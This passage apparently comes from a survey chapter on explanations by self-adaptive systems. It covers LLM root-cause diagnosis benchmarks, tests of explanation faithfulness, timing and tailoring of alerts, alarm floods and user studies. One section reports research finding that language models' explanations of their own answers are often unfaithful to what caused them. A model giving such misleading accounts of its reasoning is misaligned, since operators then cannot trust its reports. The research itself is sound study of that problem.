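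In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tested this explanation by giving GPT-5.2 the same extracted evidence each time and varying only the rules for interpreting it. GPT-5.2 solved 14 per cent of the cases without rules, 19 per cent with rules that a model wrote from just the names of the faults and measurements, 24 per cent with rules that the researchers compiled with an AI assistant, and 36 per cent with rules that a program derived from failures in a sister installation. The program could derive its rules only because someone had recorded the true causes of those failures. The results still suggest that explicit knowledge about a system remains valuable when a language model does the reasoning.

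### Right causes, missing evidence

An agent can give the correct diagnosis after an incomplete investigation. For each failure in Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues listed the facts needed to justify the diagnosis, and allowed for different ways of establishing them. In one case, a service received no traffic because it was configured to use only backends with a "production" label, and its backends lacked that label. An agent that read the service's configuration but never checked the backends' labels could still name the right fault.

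GPT-5 often did something like this. It was right in 68 per cent of cases on each application, but it lacked the complete evidence for nearly half of its correct answers on the online shop (33 per cent of all cases) and over 40 per cent on the ticket system (29 per cent of all cases). Some of these answers may have been sound inferences from partial evidence rather than lucky guesses, but an explanation based on them would still contain a step that nobody had checked. GPT-5 solved none of the hardest group of faults in the ticket system, and the best model solved 29 per cent.

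*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) found the same gap in 5,000 recorded investigations by language-model agents. Agents that located the fault correctly often failed to reconstruct how it had spread, particularly from one affected service to the next. In successful investigations, agents tended to stay with the affected services and use the evidence they had retrieved, while in failed ones they more often turned to other services or ignored a decisive finding. How a fault spread is a large part of the explanation for an operator. "B's sensor failed" does not explain slow responses on server A unless the message also includes the shutdown and the transfer of the load.

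### Reports from engineers at work

Results from working systems are scarcer than benchmark scores. Huang and colleagues compared agents with and without OpsHarness on incidents from the cloud provider, and the average share of correct first answers rose from 24 to 74 per cent with it. In one incident they describe, OpsHarness gave the on-call engineer three possible causes, which the engineer checked in order. The first two were wrong and the third, a fault in database synchronisation, was right. An operator who had accepted the top answer would have started repairing a healthy part. When the failure recurred the next day, OpsHarness ranked the synchronisation fault first and finished in under two minutes.

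At a company that used *Log-Insight*, a program for diagnosing live incidents, engineers initially hesitated to act on summaries written by a language model. According to *Log-Insight* (2026), each report therefore includes the exact log patterns behind its hypotheses and the percentages of failed and successful requests in which each pattern appears. Engineers can check these figures in the log database before acting. The operations team said this was their main reason for adopting the program, and they used the evidence even when they already trusted the conclusion.

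Two studies of software testing reached similar conclusions, though a failed test is less urgent than an outage. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) reports that practitioners at the network equipment maker Westermo valued relevant log lines even when they rejected the proposed cause. They found the confidence values hard to interpret, and plausible but wrong conclusions could mislead them. A setup with several cooperating agents took three times as long as a single agent and did not produce better reports.

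*LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) reports that Google's Auto-Diagnose received 517 pieces of feedback from 437 developers, a feedback rate of about 0.2 per cent of findings. According to the paper, dissatisfied users probably respond more often than satisfied ones. The feedback also provides little information about developers who believed a wrong diagnosis.

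### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An experimenter can test an explanation by changing the alleged cause, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The cluster's manager is easy to test this way because its developers can simulate any combination of sensor reading and real temperature.

| B's sensor reads | B's real temperature | Manager's decision |
|---|---|---|
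| 95 °C | 55 °C | Switch B off |
| 95 °C | 95 °C | Switch B off |
| 55 °C | 55 °C | Leave B on |
| 55 °C | 95 °C | Leave B on |

The manager's decision changes with the sensor reading, not with B's actual temperature, so "The manager switched B off because B's sensor read 95 °C" passes the test and "because B overheated" fails it. The test does not require access to the manager's internal reasoning, so it would work equally well on a neural network.

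Like the definition of a reason that Gärdenfors discusses, the test misses causes that are each sufficient alone, such as a smoke alarm and a high temperature reading, unless the experimenter removes them together. Changing one input can also create a combination that never occurs in practice, and a learned controller's reaction to it may reveal little about how the controller normally behaves.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies this approach to language models that explain their own decisions. A model first judges a sentence such as "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and gives a reason. The experimenter then inserts the word "secretly" and asks again. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the judgement changes, and should not present it as the reason if the judgement stays the same. This test shows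 whether a model discloses the influence of the inserted word, but not what led to its original judgement.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model itself edits the input in a way that should change its answer. The researchers then check whether the answer does change and measure how small the edit is. The size of the edit matters because rewriting the whole input would probably change the answer without revealing what the first answer depended on.

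A third kind of test edits the explanation instead of the input. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), a model receives its own explanation as supporting text, rewrites it to favour a different answer, and answers the question again in a new session with the rewritten text. The original explanation counts as faithful if the answer changes as intended. However, this result mainly shows that the model follows the text it is given. A model could follow any persuasive explanation, including one unrelated to its original answer.

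### Language models' accounts of their own decisions

Results are mixed on whether explanations written by language models are faithful. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) cites earlier work in which misleading features planted in a question biased a model's written reasoning, and a 2024 study that found low faithfulness across models. Its own experiments tested reports such as "I'm uncertain", which appear to describe a model's internal state. Rewording the situation shifted these reports even though the state they were supposed to describe had not changed.

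*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) comes to a more favourable conclusion. Other models had to predict how a model would answer variations of a question, once with its explanation of the original answer and once without. The measure is the difference between the two success rates:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The explanations improved the predictions, so they contain information about how the model behaves. These findings are compatible because an explanation can describe a model's general tendencies well enough to help with predictions and still be wrong about what caused a particular answer. General tendencies may be enough for an operator who wants to know how a manager will treat the next hot server, but an operator diagnosing the last shutdown needs to know what caused it.

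These studies apply directly to the cluster only if a language model is the manager. If the model only describes what a separate manager did, its accounts of its own decisions do not matter, and the test has to vary the manager's inputs, as in the table of temperatures.

### Letting language models phrase but not originate causes

Given these results, designers could restrict a language model to putting recorded causes into words. Each statement in its message would have to match an entry in the knowledge base, and a program could reject any message that mentions a cause that has no entry. This would prevent the model from inventing a failed fan. It would also avoid the weakness that Wang and colleagues measured, because the causal links would come from the manager's records.

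Even with this restriction, phrasing can mislead an operator. A check that only looks for a matching entry might accept both "B's sensor read 95 °C" and "B reached 95 °C". Dropping "probably" from a diagnosis, or leaving out the assumption about the sensor, would also mislead, even though neither adds a new cause. The check would therefore have to confirm that each statement is correctly presented as an observation, assumption or conclusion, and that the explanation includes the entries the decision depended on.

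A strict ban could also exclude correct explanations. If the air conditioning failed and the cluster's model did not include it, the recorded chain would not contain the correct cause, but a language model that had read the building's maintenance messages might find it. The best scores on cloud incidents are too high to dismiss such suggestions, and the third answer in Huang and colleagues' incident was correct. With a learned controller, there may be no recorded chain at all. The language model could then put the channel values or a tested counterfactual into words, but any further reason it gave would be made up.

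*EviRCA* (2026) extracts evidence using code with fixed rules, then uses a language model only to infer the cause from that evidence. An operator can reproduce the evidence, but the cause remains the model's inference.

For the cluster, the most sensible arrangement is to let the language model suggest causes but keep them apart from the recorded ones. A message could read:

"The system recorded that the manager switched B off because B's sensor read 95 °C and the manager treated the sensor as healthy. A language model suggested that this morning's firmware update made the sensor misread, but this has not been confirmed. You can check this by comparing the two thermometers on another server that received the update."

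If the comparison supports the suggestion, the operator can confirm it. The manager can then add the update to its history as a probable cause, along with the evidence and the operator's name.

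## When an explanation is sent, to whom and in what form

The correction about B's sensor is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, ideally before they order a new fan. The manager therefore has to decide when to send an explanation, to whom, and how much to include. Each message distracts the operator from other work, so sending everything to everyone isn't a safe default.

### Four triggers

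A manager can explain itself continuously, on request, when it detects an anomaly, or when it predicts that its behaviour will surprise the operator.

| Trigger | In the cluster | What it misses | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous output | The console shows every decision with its reasons | Nothing that the manager has recorded, though the operator may overlook it | High and constant, because the operator has to watch and sift |
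| Request | The operator asks why B is off | Anything the operator has not noticed or does not think to question | No interruptions, but asking takes effort in a crisis |
| Detected anomaly | The 95 °C reading sets off a message | Puzzling or harmful behaviour that looks normal | Depends on the detector, and false alarms interrupt as much as real ones |
| Predicted surprise | A message announces the shutdown beforehand | Surprises that the manager does not foresee | Low if the predictions are good |

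Most research assumes that users will ask for explanations. In *When to explain*, Krause and Vossen (2020) argue that many people who need one never ask, and they list other signs an agent could use, though they have not yet tested the list. The agent might notice something urgent that the person has overlooked, find that its own decision is uncertain, or detect confusion from lowered eyebrows, a rising tone of voice, or an "um", which signals more uncertainty than an "uh". An operator at a console gives fewer signs of confusion than someone facing a robot, although reopening the same log several times could be one.

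*Explanatory AI for pertinent communication in autonomic systems*, by Pol, Dessalles and Diaconescu, describes a dialogue system that is based on anomaly detection and starts a conversation only in exceptional situations. A communication interface represents sensor data in conceptual spaces, where each dimension is a measurable quality and a region corresponds to a concept. For example, B's temperature and load might form a point in the region "too hot for this load". The interface builds a knowledge base from these concepts, which the dialogue system uses to produce a relevant conversation. The researchers built a proof of concept for a smart home.

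In the cluster, such a system would react at once to the 95 °C reading. But if every measurement stayed within its usual range, it might not report that the manager had throttled both servers on a busy afternoon. The owners would still want to know, because the manager had given up their latency goal.

### Predicting what will surprise the operator

Gervasio, Myers and colleagues became interested in surprise while developing teams of autonomous agents (*Explanation to Avert Surprise*, 2018). When an agent suddenly changed course, the researchers usually suspected a fault, then found that it had a good reason. They concluded that an agent should explain such an action before its effects appear. For example, if a firefighting drone announces that it will divert to a fast-growing fire, its supervisor can still send a different drone instead.

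Their method relies on expectations that any teammate would reasonably have, and does not require a detailed model of each user. It looks for seven ways an agent may violate those expectations. The agent may depart from its past behaviour, respond to an unusual situation, act on information that the person lacks, or go against a stated preference. It may also choose between equally good options, change its plan, or take an indirect route.

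Shutting down B would match several of these. Overheating is unusual, the operator has not seen the temperature reading, and losing B will probably push latency over the owners' limit. The manager could therefore announce, "B's sensor reads 95 °C, so B is about to shut down. Latency will probably exceed 200 ms." However, general expectations do not cover what a particular operator knows. The manager could not predict why someone who had just measured B's temperature by hand would be surprised.

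Gervasio and colleagues tried early explanations on four people who had to work out what a group of drones was doing. All four found them useful, and one singled out explanations of counterintuitive actions and big changes. This is encouraging, but four people are too few to show how often an early explanation is worth the interruption.

A larger study, *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), compared early and late explanations of failures. Its 186 participants watched three videos of a robot that had to put a screw into a container. An experimenter interfered, for example by emptying the screw bin. One version of the robot checked its assumptions as it worked and reported a violated one before attempting the action that would fail. A second reported the failed action afterwards, and a third said only that it could not complete its task.

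Participants rated whether the explanation came at an appropriate time on a scale from 1 to 7. The early version averaged 5.5, the second 4.4 and the third 3.8. The last two delivered their messages at the same point, so the difference suggests that people judge timing partly by content. The early message also contained more useful information, because it gave the cause, while the second gave only the failed action. When the bin was empty, 63 per cent of participants identified the cause after the early message, compared with 38 and 24 per cent after the other two. The study supports checking assumptions and reporting violations early, but it cannot separate the effect of the timing from that of the added information.

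### Explaining as an action with a cost

An early explanation may delay a repair while the operator reads it. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats explaining as one of the system's possible actions. The system's planner includes an explanation in a strategy only if it improves the expected result.

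The method needs a model of the system, its surroundings and the operator, including how an explanation would affect the operator's ability to help and the drawbacks of giving one. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the expected utility of different strategies, with and without an explanation, by working through the states the model can reach and the probability of each step. Li and colleagues used PRISM-games, which analyses models in which several players make choices and chance determines the rest. An attacker can be one of the players, so the system can look for a strategy that works well even against hostile choices. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan had already used such games in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) to model factors that affect how people take part in running a system.

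*Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020) uses the case of an adaptive news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests to make it unavailable. A sudden surge could also come from readers following a big story, and blocking them would deny them the site just as an attack would. An operator may be better at telling the two apart, but the site slows down while the operator decides. The system decides whether to explain based on what it knows about the operator's capability and the burden of generating the explanation. Garlan and Schmerl also count the risk of a bad human judgement against explaining. The case study illustrates how the method reaches a decision, but does not establish that the model predicts how real operators behave.

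A simplified calculation, which leaves out most of the model, shows the principle. Let p₀ be the chance of a correct intervention without an explanation, p₁ the chance with one, V the value of a correct intervention and C the cost of the delay:

net benefit = (p₁ − p₀) × V − C

| Situation | p₀ | p₁ | V | Gain | C | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 0.6 | 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
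| Minor problem | 0.6 | 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Operator nearly certain to know the cause | 0.75 | 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Misleading explanation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | −20 | 15 | −35 |

The explanation is worth the delay only in the first case. With the same probabilities and cost, a correct intervention must be worth more than 75 to justify explaining. The last row could describe the false message that B overheated, which would do harm even if it arrived instantly.

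The result depends heavily on estimated probabilities. If the explanation in the first row raised the chance of a correct intervention to only 0.7, the gain would be 10 and the manager should not send it. A new cluster has no record of its operators' decisions from which to estimate these probabilities.

The calculation also covers one decision at a time, so it leaves out later effects. An operator who receives many marginally useful messages may stop reading them. But explanations can also improve operators' knowledge of the system, and so their ability to intervene, as Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems*. They applied the approach to a realistic industrial control system and extended it to choosing which kind of explanation to give. In a related paper, *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*,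 Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021) consider notifying operators before a task arrives so that they are ready for it.

The manager can often avoid the delay by acting before anyone reads its explanation. If server B might be overheating, waiting for someone to read a message could destroy it. The manager can shut B down and send its reasons at the same time, which takes less of the operator's attention. For a risky action that can wait, such as restarting B to test the sensor, the manager should send the explanation first.

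Another limit of valuing explanations by the interventions they improve is that a message to someone who cannot intervene would be worth nothing. Yet the cluster's owners may have to explain to their own customers why responses were slow.

### Fitting the message to its reader

Blumreiter and colleagues give the Windows blue screen as an example of an explanation poorly suited to its reader, because it "explains" a failure in terms of memory locations. A system can avoid this by preparing different explanations for different types of reader and then adjusting them to the individual. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) proposes making these individual adjustments at runtime, because people differ in preferences, knowledge and attention, and may want to hide some kinds of explanation as they gain experience.

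*SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) presents a working explanation system for rule-based smart environments. In its example, a kitchen television mutes itself during meetings in nearby rooms because someone has set up a rule. Users can ask for an explanation by voice, by scanning a tag or through a dashboard. The system searches recent logs for a rule whose conditions and actions match the event, then chooses one of four views of the explanation.

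| View | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Full | The rule, who created it and the facts that triggered it |
| Fact | The facts that triggered the rule |
| Rule | The rule |
| Simplified | That somebody's rule caused the event, without the rule itself |

SmartEx starts with all four views and removes unsuitable ones by checking, in order, what the user is doing, how often the user has faced the same puzzling situation in the last three months, the user's technical skill and the user's role. A busy person gets less detail than someone on a break. SmartEx skips any step that would remove every remaining view, and returns the most detailed view left.

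In the example, Bob already knows the rule, so he is told only that a meeting is in progress and the television was on. His colleague Alice gets the full explanation. Dana, a visitor, learns only that Bob has set up a rule and that it has just taken effect. This keeps the details of the meeting private but tells her little about why the sound was turned off.

The published selection rules do not produce Dana's message. They remove the simplified view for anyone facing a situation for the first time, as Dana is, and the later step for guests cannot restore it. Sadeghi and colleagues present these rules as a simplified version, so their software may work differently. The mismatch still shows why a system should decide what a person is allowed to see before considering what would suit them, since a preference for detail could otherwise override privacy.

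Sadeghi and colleagues tested SmartEx in several scenarios in their laboratory and showed that it could generate different messages for the same event, but they left user studies to later work. The method also assumes that no two rules duplicate each other or conflict, so it doesn't cover some of the situations that residents would find most confusing.

Peña-Cáceres, Mestre and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic generation of explanations in autonomous systems*, use a trained model to predict whether an explanation is needed, when to give it and how much attention it should demand. The model also selects the content, such as what happened, why, or how the user should respond. A second program puts these choices, the system's logs and the user's profile into a template, and a language model then writes the message. The researchers adapted GPT-3.5 for this last step with 228 smart-home examples.

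Thirty evaluators rated explanations for ten scenarios without knowing which method had produced each message. They rated how well each message fitted the situation on a scale from 1 to 5. The adapted model scored 4.6 with the detailed template. The unadapted model scored 3.5 with the same template and 2.7 with a simple request. Both the template and the additional training seem to help.

In a separate survey, 118 people read five scenarios with explanations from the system. About 66 per cent of the usefulness ratings were positive. Pleasantness ratings were lower, with only 40 per cent positive and 38 per cent negative. One scenario, in which the house loudspeakers announce during a video conference that the system has ordered groceries, may show why. The information could be useful, but the system could easily have sent it as a silent notification.

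The survey, which used imagined situations, gave everyone the same five messages, so it could not show whether tailoring messages to individuals improved them. Peña-Cáceres and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the timing or delivery, and that some participants thought loudspeaker messages could be uncomfortable. Their system has no specific check against invented causes, so a well-tailored message could still give a false cause.

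A fixed profile can also go out of date during a single incident, since an engineer who did not know the stop rule at noon may know it by one o'clock. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) describes a system that tracks the listener and the conversation, and changes its explanation strategy as its estimates of them change.

### Alarm floods

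Even well-written messages become useless when too many arrive at once. Engineers in industrial control rooms call this an alarm flood, commonly defined as more than ten new alarms in ten minutes for one operator. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, operators faced 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The operators had to keep acknowledging alarms, so they had little chance to work out what connected them.

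Alarms can flood an operator even when all of them are correct. Suppose the cluster runs 30 applications, each with its own latency alarm. When B shuts down and A takes the whole load, all 30 alarms could go off within a minute. The one message that gives the cause, a disagreement between B's two thermometers, could be anywhere among them. Adding a full explanation to each alarm would make the list longer without making that message easier to find.

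The manager groups alarms using the causal links in the knowledge base. These links trace the higher latency to B's shutdown, so the manager can collect the 30 alarms under one message about B. Grouping could hide an application with a separate fault, such as a failing database, so the manager should include only alarms that the shutdown would explain. If A's load should make every application about 140 ms slower and one is 900 ms slower, that one needs its own message. The operator should also be able to open the group and see each alarm.

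The manager then has to rank the remaining messages. Ranking by severity would put missed latency goals above a disagreement between two thermometers, although only the disagreement shows what to repair. It is better to rank messages by whether the recipient can act on them and how soon they must do so. The net benefit calculated above could serve as a score if the manager also subtracts the benefit lost by displacing other messages. Designers also have to avoid marking most alarms as urgent, because operators then can't use the ranking to decide what to handle first.

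If nobody responds to a message, the system can escalate it. Peña-Cáceres and colleagues distinguish messages that are invisible, slightly noticeable or demand full attention. The cluster's manager could start with a notice on the console, telephone the on-call engineer if latency stayed above its limit for five minutes, and try a second engineer after another ten. The second engineer has not seen the earlier messages, so the call should include the cause, what others have already tried, and whether someone is working on the problem or has only silenced the alarm.

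### The same shutdown for two readers

By the time the latency alarms arrive, the manager has compared the thermometers and revised its belief about B. The on-call engineer needs the evidence, the remaining doubt and a next step:

"**B is off, probably because of a faulty temperature sensor (98%).** Latency is 340 ms (limit 200 ms) because A carries the whole load. The manager shut B down when its sensor read 95 °C, but a second probe read 55 °C at the same time. Please approve a test start of B without load and check its temperature with a handheld thermometer. The fan and the probe could both have failed, so stop the test if B is hot. This message covers 30 latency alarms."

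The service owner cannot test a sensor, and mainly needs to know the effect on the service, the reason and whether to do anything:

"**The service is slower than agreed.** Responses take 340 ms, above your limit of 200 ms, because one of the two servers is off. The system switched it off to protect it after a temperature reading that was probably wrong. The on-call engineer has been asked to test it. You do not need to decide anything now. The next update will arrive within 30 minutes."

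The owner's version leaves out the probability, the second probe and the test procedure, but it keeps "probably" and does not claim that the server overheated.

For the later conflict between latency and power, the owner needs the longer message, which explains the throttling decision in full. The engineer only needs to know that the manager has throttled the servers deliberately and that there is no fault to look for.

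## Experiments on whether people understand a self-explaining system better

The message to the on-call engineer gives a cause, the remaining doubt and a next step. Only experiments with people can show whether this helps the engineer understand the manager better. Few researchers have run such experiments on self-explaining systems, and those who have did not all measure the same thing.

### Five outcomes that studies measure

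| Outcome | Usual measure | Example for the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of an explanation, or a choice between several | "Was the message about B clear and useful?" |
| Self-rated understanding | A rating by the participant | "How well do you understand why B is off?" |
| Tested understanding | Questions with a right answer | "If B had been at 95 °C but its sensor had read 55 °C, would the manager have left B on?" |
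| Trust | A questionnaire, or a judgement that the system acted correctly | "Do you trust the manager?" |
| Task performance | Accuracy or speed at a piece of work | The time an operator takes to find the faulty sensor |

Satisfaction and self-rated understanding are the easiest to measure, but they cannot replace the other three measures. An operator who received the false message that B overheated might find it clear, feel that the shutdown made sense and rate both highly. The same operator would probably get the test question wrong, because the message implies that the manager reacts to B's real temperature. The right answer is yes, since the manager reacts only to the reading. People can report a gap in their understanding only if they have noticed it. Ratings are still useful for finding wording that readers struggle with.

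Trust scores are harder to interpret because a higher score is not always better. A good explanation should raise the operator's trust when the manager has made a good decision and lower it when the manager has relied on a broken sensor. An experiment in which the manager is always right can detect only the rise in trust.

How well a test measures understanding depends on its questions. An operator can answer "What did B's sensor read?" by copying from the message. The question in the table requires the operator to apply the explanation to a case it does not mention. Sukkerd and colleagues did something similar when they asked whether a robot's route suited a list of prices. Task performance is closest to what the cluster's owners care about, but it also depends on skill and luck. An experienced engineer might find the faulty sensor quickly without learning why the manager had relied on it.

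### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) directly compared ratings with test results in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The first agent was rewarded for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible, and the third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to lose a life quickly.

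Participants saw a situation from the game and an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and had to pick the agent's goal from the four. Every question has a definite right answer because the experimenters know which reward they used. A developer faces a similar task when a learned controller may be pursuing a goal its designers did not intend.

The 100 participants came from Prolific, an online service that recruits people for studies. Each answered four questions about each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

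| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants rated their understanding almost the same with the sentence about the next action as with the video, but those who read the sentence did little better than guessing. The reward forecast came second in accuracy but last in self-rated understanding. Participants' confidence in individual answers was an equally poor guide to accuracy. With the sentence, they were confident or very confident in 220 of the 400 answers, but only about 28 per cent of those were right. With the video, however, accuracy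 rose with confidence, from 31 per cent of the answers marked "unconfident" to 60 per cent of those marked "very confident".

The video and the reward forecast may have done better because both cover a stretch of time, whereas a single step to the left is consistent with any of the four goals. Similarly, an operator who knew only that a learned manager was about to throttle both servers could not tell whether it was saving power or protecting the hardware.

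The averages make the reward forecast look more useful than it was. Participants' accuracy with it was 50.5 per cent for the agent that tried to lose a life and close to chance for the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. Accuracy with the video also varied, from 69 per cent for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts to 41 per cent for the one that ate dots, which participants often mistook for the hunter.

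The highlighted image seems to have misled people. For each of the four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen a neural network relies on for a given goal differ from the parts people think matter, so that people draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate image.

The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much the video added to what people could infer from the game situation alone. It also had no attention checks after the opening questions, and several participants wrote that the task or the explanations confused them. Clearer instructions might have raised the scores. But the confusion would not make the ratings a good measure of what people learned, because participants rated the next-action sentence highly despite learning so little from it. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies, which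 asked different questions about agents with different rewards, also found poor test results and high confidence.

### Engineers using XRL-DINE

The learned controller in the XRL-DINE study is more like the cluster's manager. In the 2023 version of the study, Metzger and colleagues gave 54 participants the dashboard, which breaks down each decision by goal, and asked them eight multiple-choice questions about 21 time steps of the simulated web application. The questions covered why the application was in a particular state, why the controller had chosen one action over another, how certain it had been, and which goal an action served.

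Participants answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly, whereas random answers would be expected to score 21 per cent. Scores on single questions ranged from 61 to 94 per cent, and a third of the participants got all eight right. They took an average of 77 seconds per question. Questions about why the controller had preferred one action to another were the hardest kind, with 72 per cent correct, although operators are especially likely to ask them.

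Ratings were also favourable, but less so. For usefulness, 64 per cent of ratings were positive and 15 per cent negative, while for ease of use 53 per cent were positive and 28 per cent negative. Several participants criticised the visual design. Only 22 of the 54 participants had answered all the control questions about the instructions correctly, and those 22 scored 82 per cent on the tasks. Students and researchers made up 82 per cent of the sample and people from industry 11 per cent, so the results are weak evidence about engineers who run such systems professionally.

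This version had no control group. Metzger and colleagues argued that the comparison would be unfair because engineers without the dashboard would have no realistic chance of answering. That is a reasonable argument, since some questions concerned exactly what the dashboard displays, such as the goal that a rejected action would have served. But it also means that a correct answer shows only that an engineer can read the dashboard, which is necessary but not sufficient for understanding the controller. Someone could answer all eight questions and still be unable to predict how the controller would respond to the next surge in traffic, or to notice that its designers had given revenue too little weight.

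For the 2024 journal version, Metzger and colleagues used a stronger design. They divided 73 software engineers into a treatment group with access to XRL-DINE and a control group without it. They analysed how well participants answered concrete questions about the controller's decisions, how confident they were, how useful they found the dashboard and how they used it. With a control group, researchers can separate what the display contributes from what engineers can work out unaided. By recording confidence alongside correctness, they can also detect the kind of overconfidence that appeared with Ms. Pacman.

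An earlier controlled experiment gives some reason for caution about displays of this type. XRL-DINE builds on reward decomposition, which *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested on 124 people in a simple strategy game. The experiment had four treatments, using bars for the kinds of reward the agent expected and images of where its attention lay, and scored how accurately people could describe how the agent worked. Only the bars and images together produced a statistically significant improvement over the control group. The participants were not experts, so engineers might well get more from the bars alone. Still, the result suggests that a breakdown by goal needs some link to the situation that produced it. For the cluster, this could mean displaying the 95 °C reading next to the bar for hardware safety.

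### Full, contrastive and no explanation

Winikoff tested whether the short contrastive explanations from the algorithm for belief-desire-intention agents work better for people than full ones. Participants recruited through Prolific read three scenarios for each of two simulated systems, a robot making pancakes and a drone helping in a search and rescue operation. Each scenario described a situation and the action the system took. A third of the participants then read a full explanation, a third read a contrastive one, and the rest read none.

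In the second scenario, for example, the robot mixed the ingredients by hand. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer. The full explanation added that the robot's goals were to make pancake mix and to make pancakes.

After each scenario, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. Those who had read an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and how well they understood the system. Participants completed a longer trust questionnaire after the third scenario for each system. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios and chose which they preferred.

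Winikoff excluded 30 of the 161 respondents for failing at least one of two attention checks, and another 27 because their short and long trust ratings of the same system disagreed too much. This left 104 people, about 35 in each group. Excluding people based on their trust ratings could bias the results, because trust was also an outcome and an explanation might itself make ratings less consistent. But the three groups remained nearly equal in size, so the exclusions probably did not fall mainly on one of them.

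| Outcome | Contrastive compared with full | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | Higher for both systems | No significant difference for either type |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in scenarios 1 and 2 | Lower with full explanations in scenarios 3 and 4 |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher in scenario 2 only | Not measured |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference | Not measured |
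| Preference | Contrastive in scenarios 1 and 2, full in 3 and 4, neither in 5 and 6 | Not measured |

The contrastive group trusted the drone more, but participants did not significantly prefer the contrastive explanation in any drone scenario. In scenario 4, the drone's battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that the drone did this instead of charging at once because it was not yet at the station. It left out the low battery, which would have been a reason for either action. Participants preferred the full explanation, which included the low battery, much as they had preferred the full explanation of the flipped pancake.

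A flaw in the materials may have contributed to the difference in trust. In scenarios 5 and 6, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanations described its task as guiding the first responder. The contrastive explanations avoided this mistake because they did not mention the task. Readers who noticed it had a good reason to trust the drone less. The trust result for the pancake robot does not have this problem and is statistically stronger (p = 0.009, compared with 0.042 for the drone).

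Surprisingly, people who read either type of explanation did not trust the system significantly more than people who read none, and in two of the six scenarios those who read full explanations were less confident that it had acted correctly. Winikoff speculates that overly long or complex explanations reduce trust. The actions were also fairly obvious. Few people need reasons for turning a pancake once the first side is ready, and a list of four reasons may make them wonder what they have missed. With about 35 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, so it does not show that explanations had no effect on trust.

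Some of these results are fragile because each outcome involved several tests. If six independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 26 per cent. After a standard correction across the tests for each outcome, both trust results and the first scenario's result on correct behaviour would still be significant. The single result on understanding would no longer be significant, and both findings that full explanations lowered confidence would narrowly miss significance.

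Much of the participants' trust also came from attitudes they already held. Their general trust in technology correlated with their trust in the pancake robot (0.52, where 1 is a perfect match) and, less strongly, in the drone (0.38). An operator's trust in the cluster's manager may likewise depend partly on attitudes that messages about B's sensor will not change.

Both systems behaved properly throughout, so more trust was the right response, and the study cannot show whether either type of explanation would help someone notice a mistake. If the robot had turned the pancake too early, the lower confidence that followed a full explanation might have been an advantage. The participants were members of the public, not operators, and they only rated their own understanding, which the study did not test. Winikoff cites a study of automated driving by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive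 explanations did not significantly improve understanding over ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

### Causes or alternatives in a smart building

*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared causal and counterfactual explanations of smart environments and found that preferences also depended on the situation. The causal explanations gave the conditions that triggered a rule, while the counterfactual ones gave the smallest change that would have led to the expected result, where possible one that the user could make. In one scene where a speaker was playing, the causal explanation was that no meeting was taking place and the social room was occupied, and the counterfactual was that the speaker would have been off during a meeting.

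Seventeen personal contacts of the researchers took part in 15-minute interviews. They looked at illustrations of six confusing scenes in a home and an office. After each scene, they ranked three slips of paper: one with a causal explanation, one with a counterfactual explanation and one with no explanation. Across the 102 rankings, the slip with no explanation was generally the least popular, and neither of the other two was a clear winner.

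At the end, participants rated the wording and the content of both types on a five-point scale.

| | Causal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 4.24 | 2.94 |
| Content | 3.53 | 3.65 |
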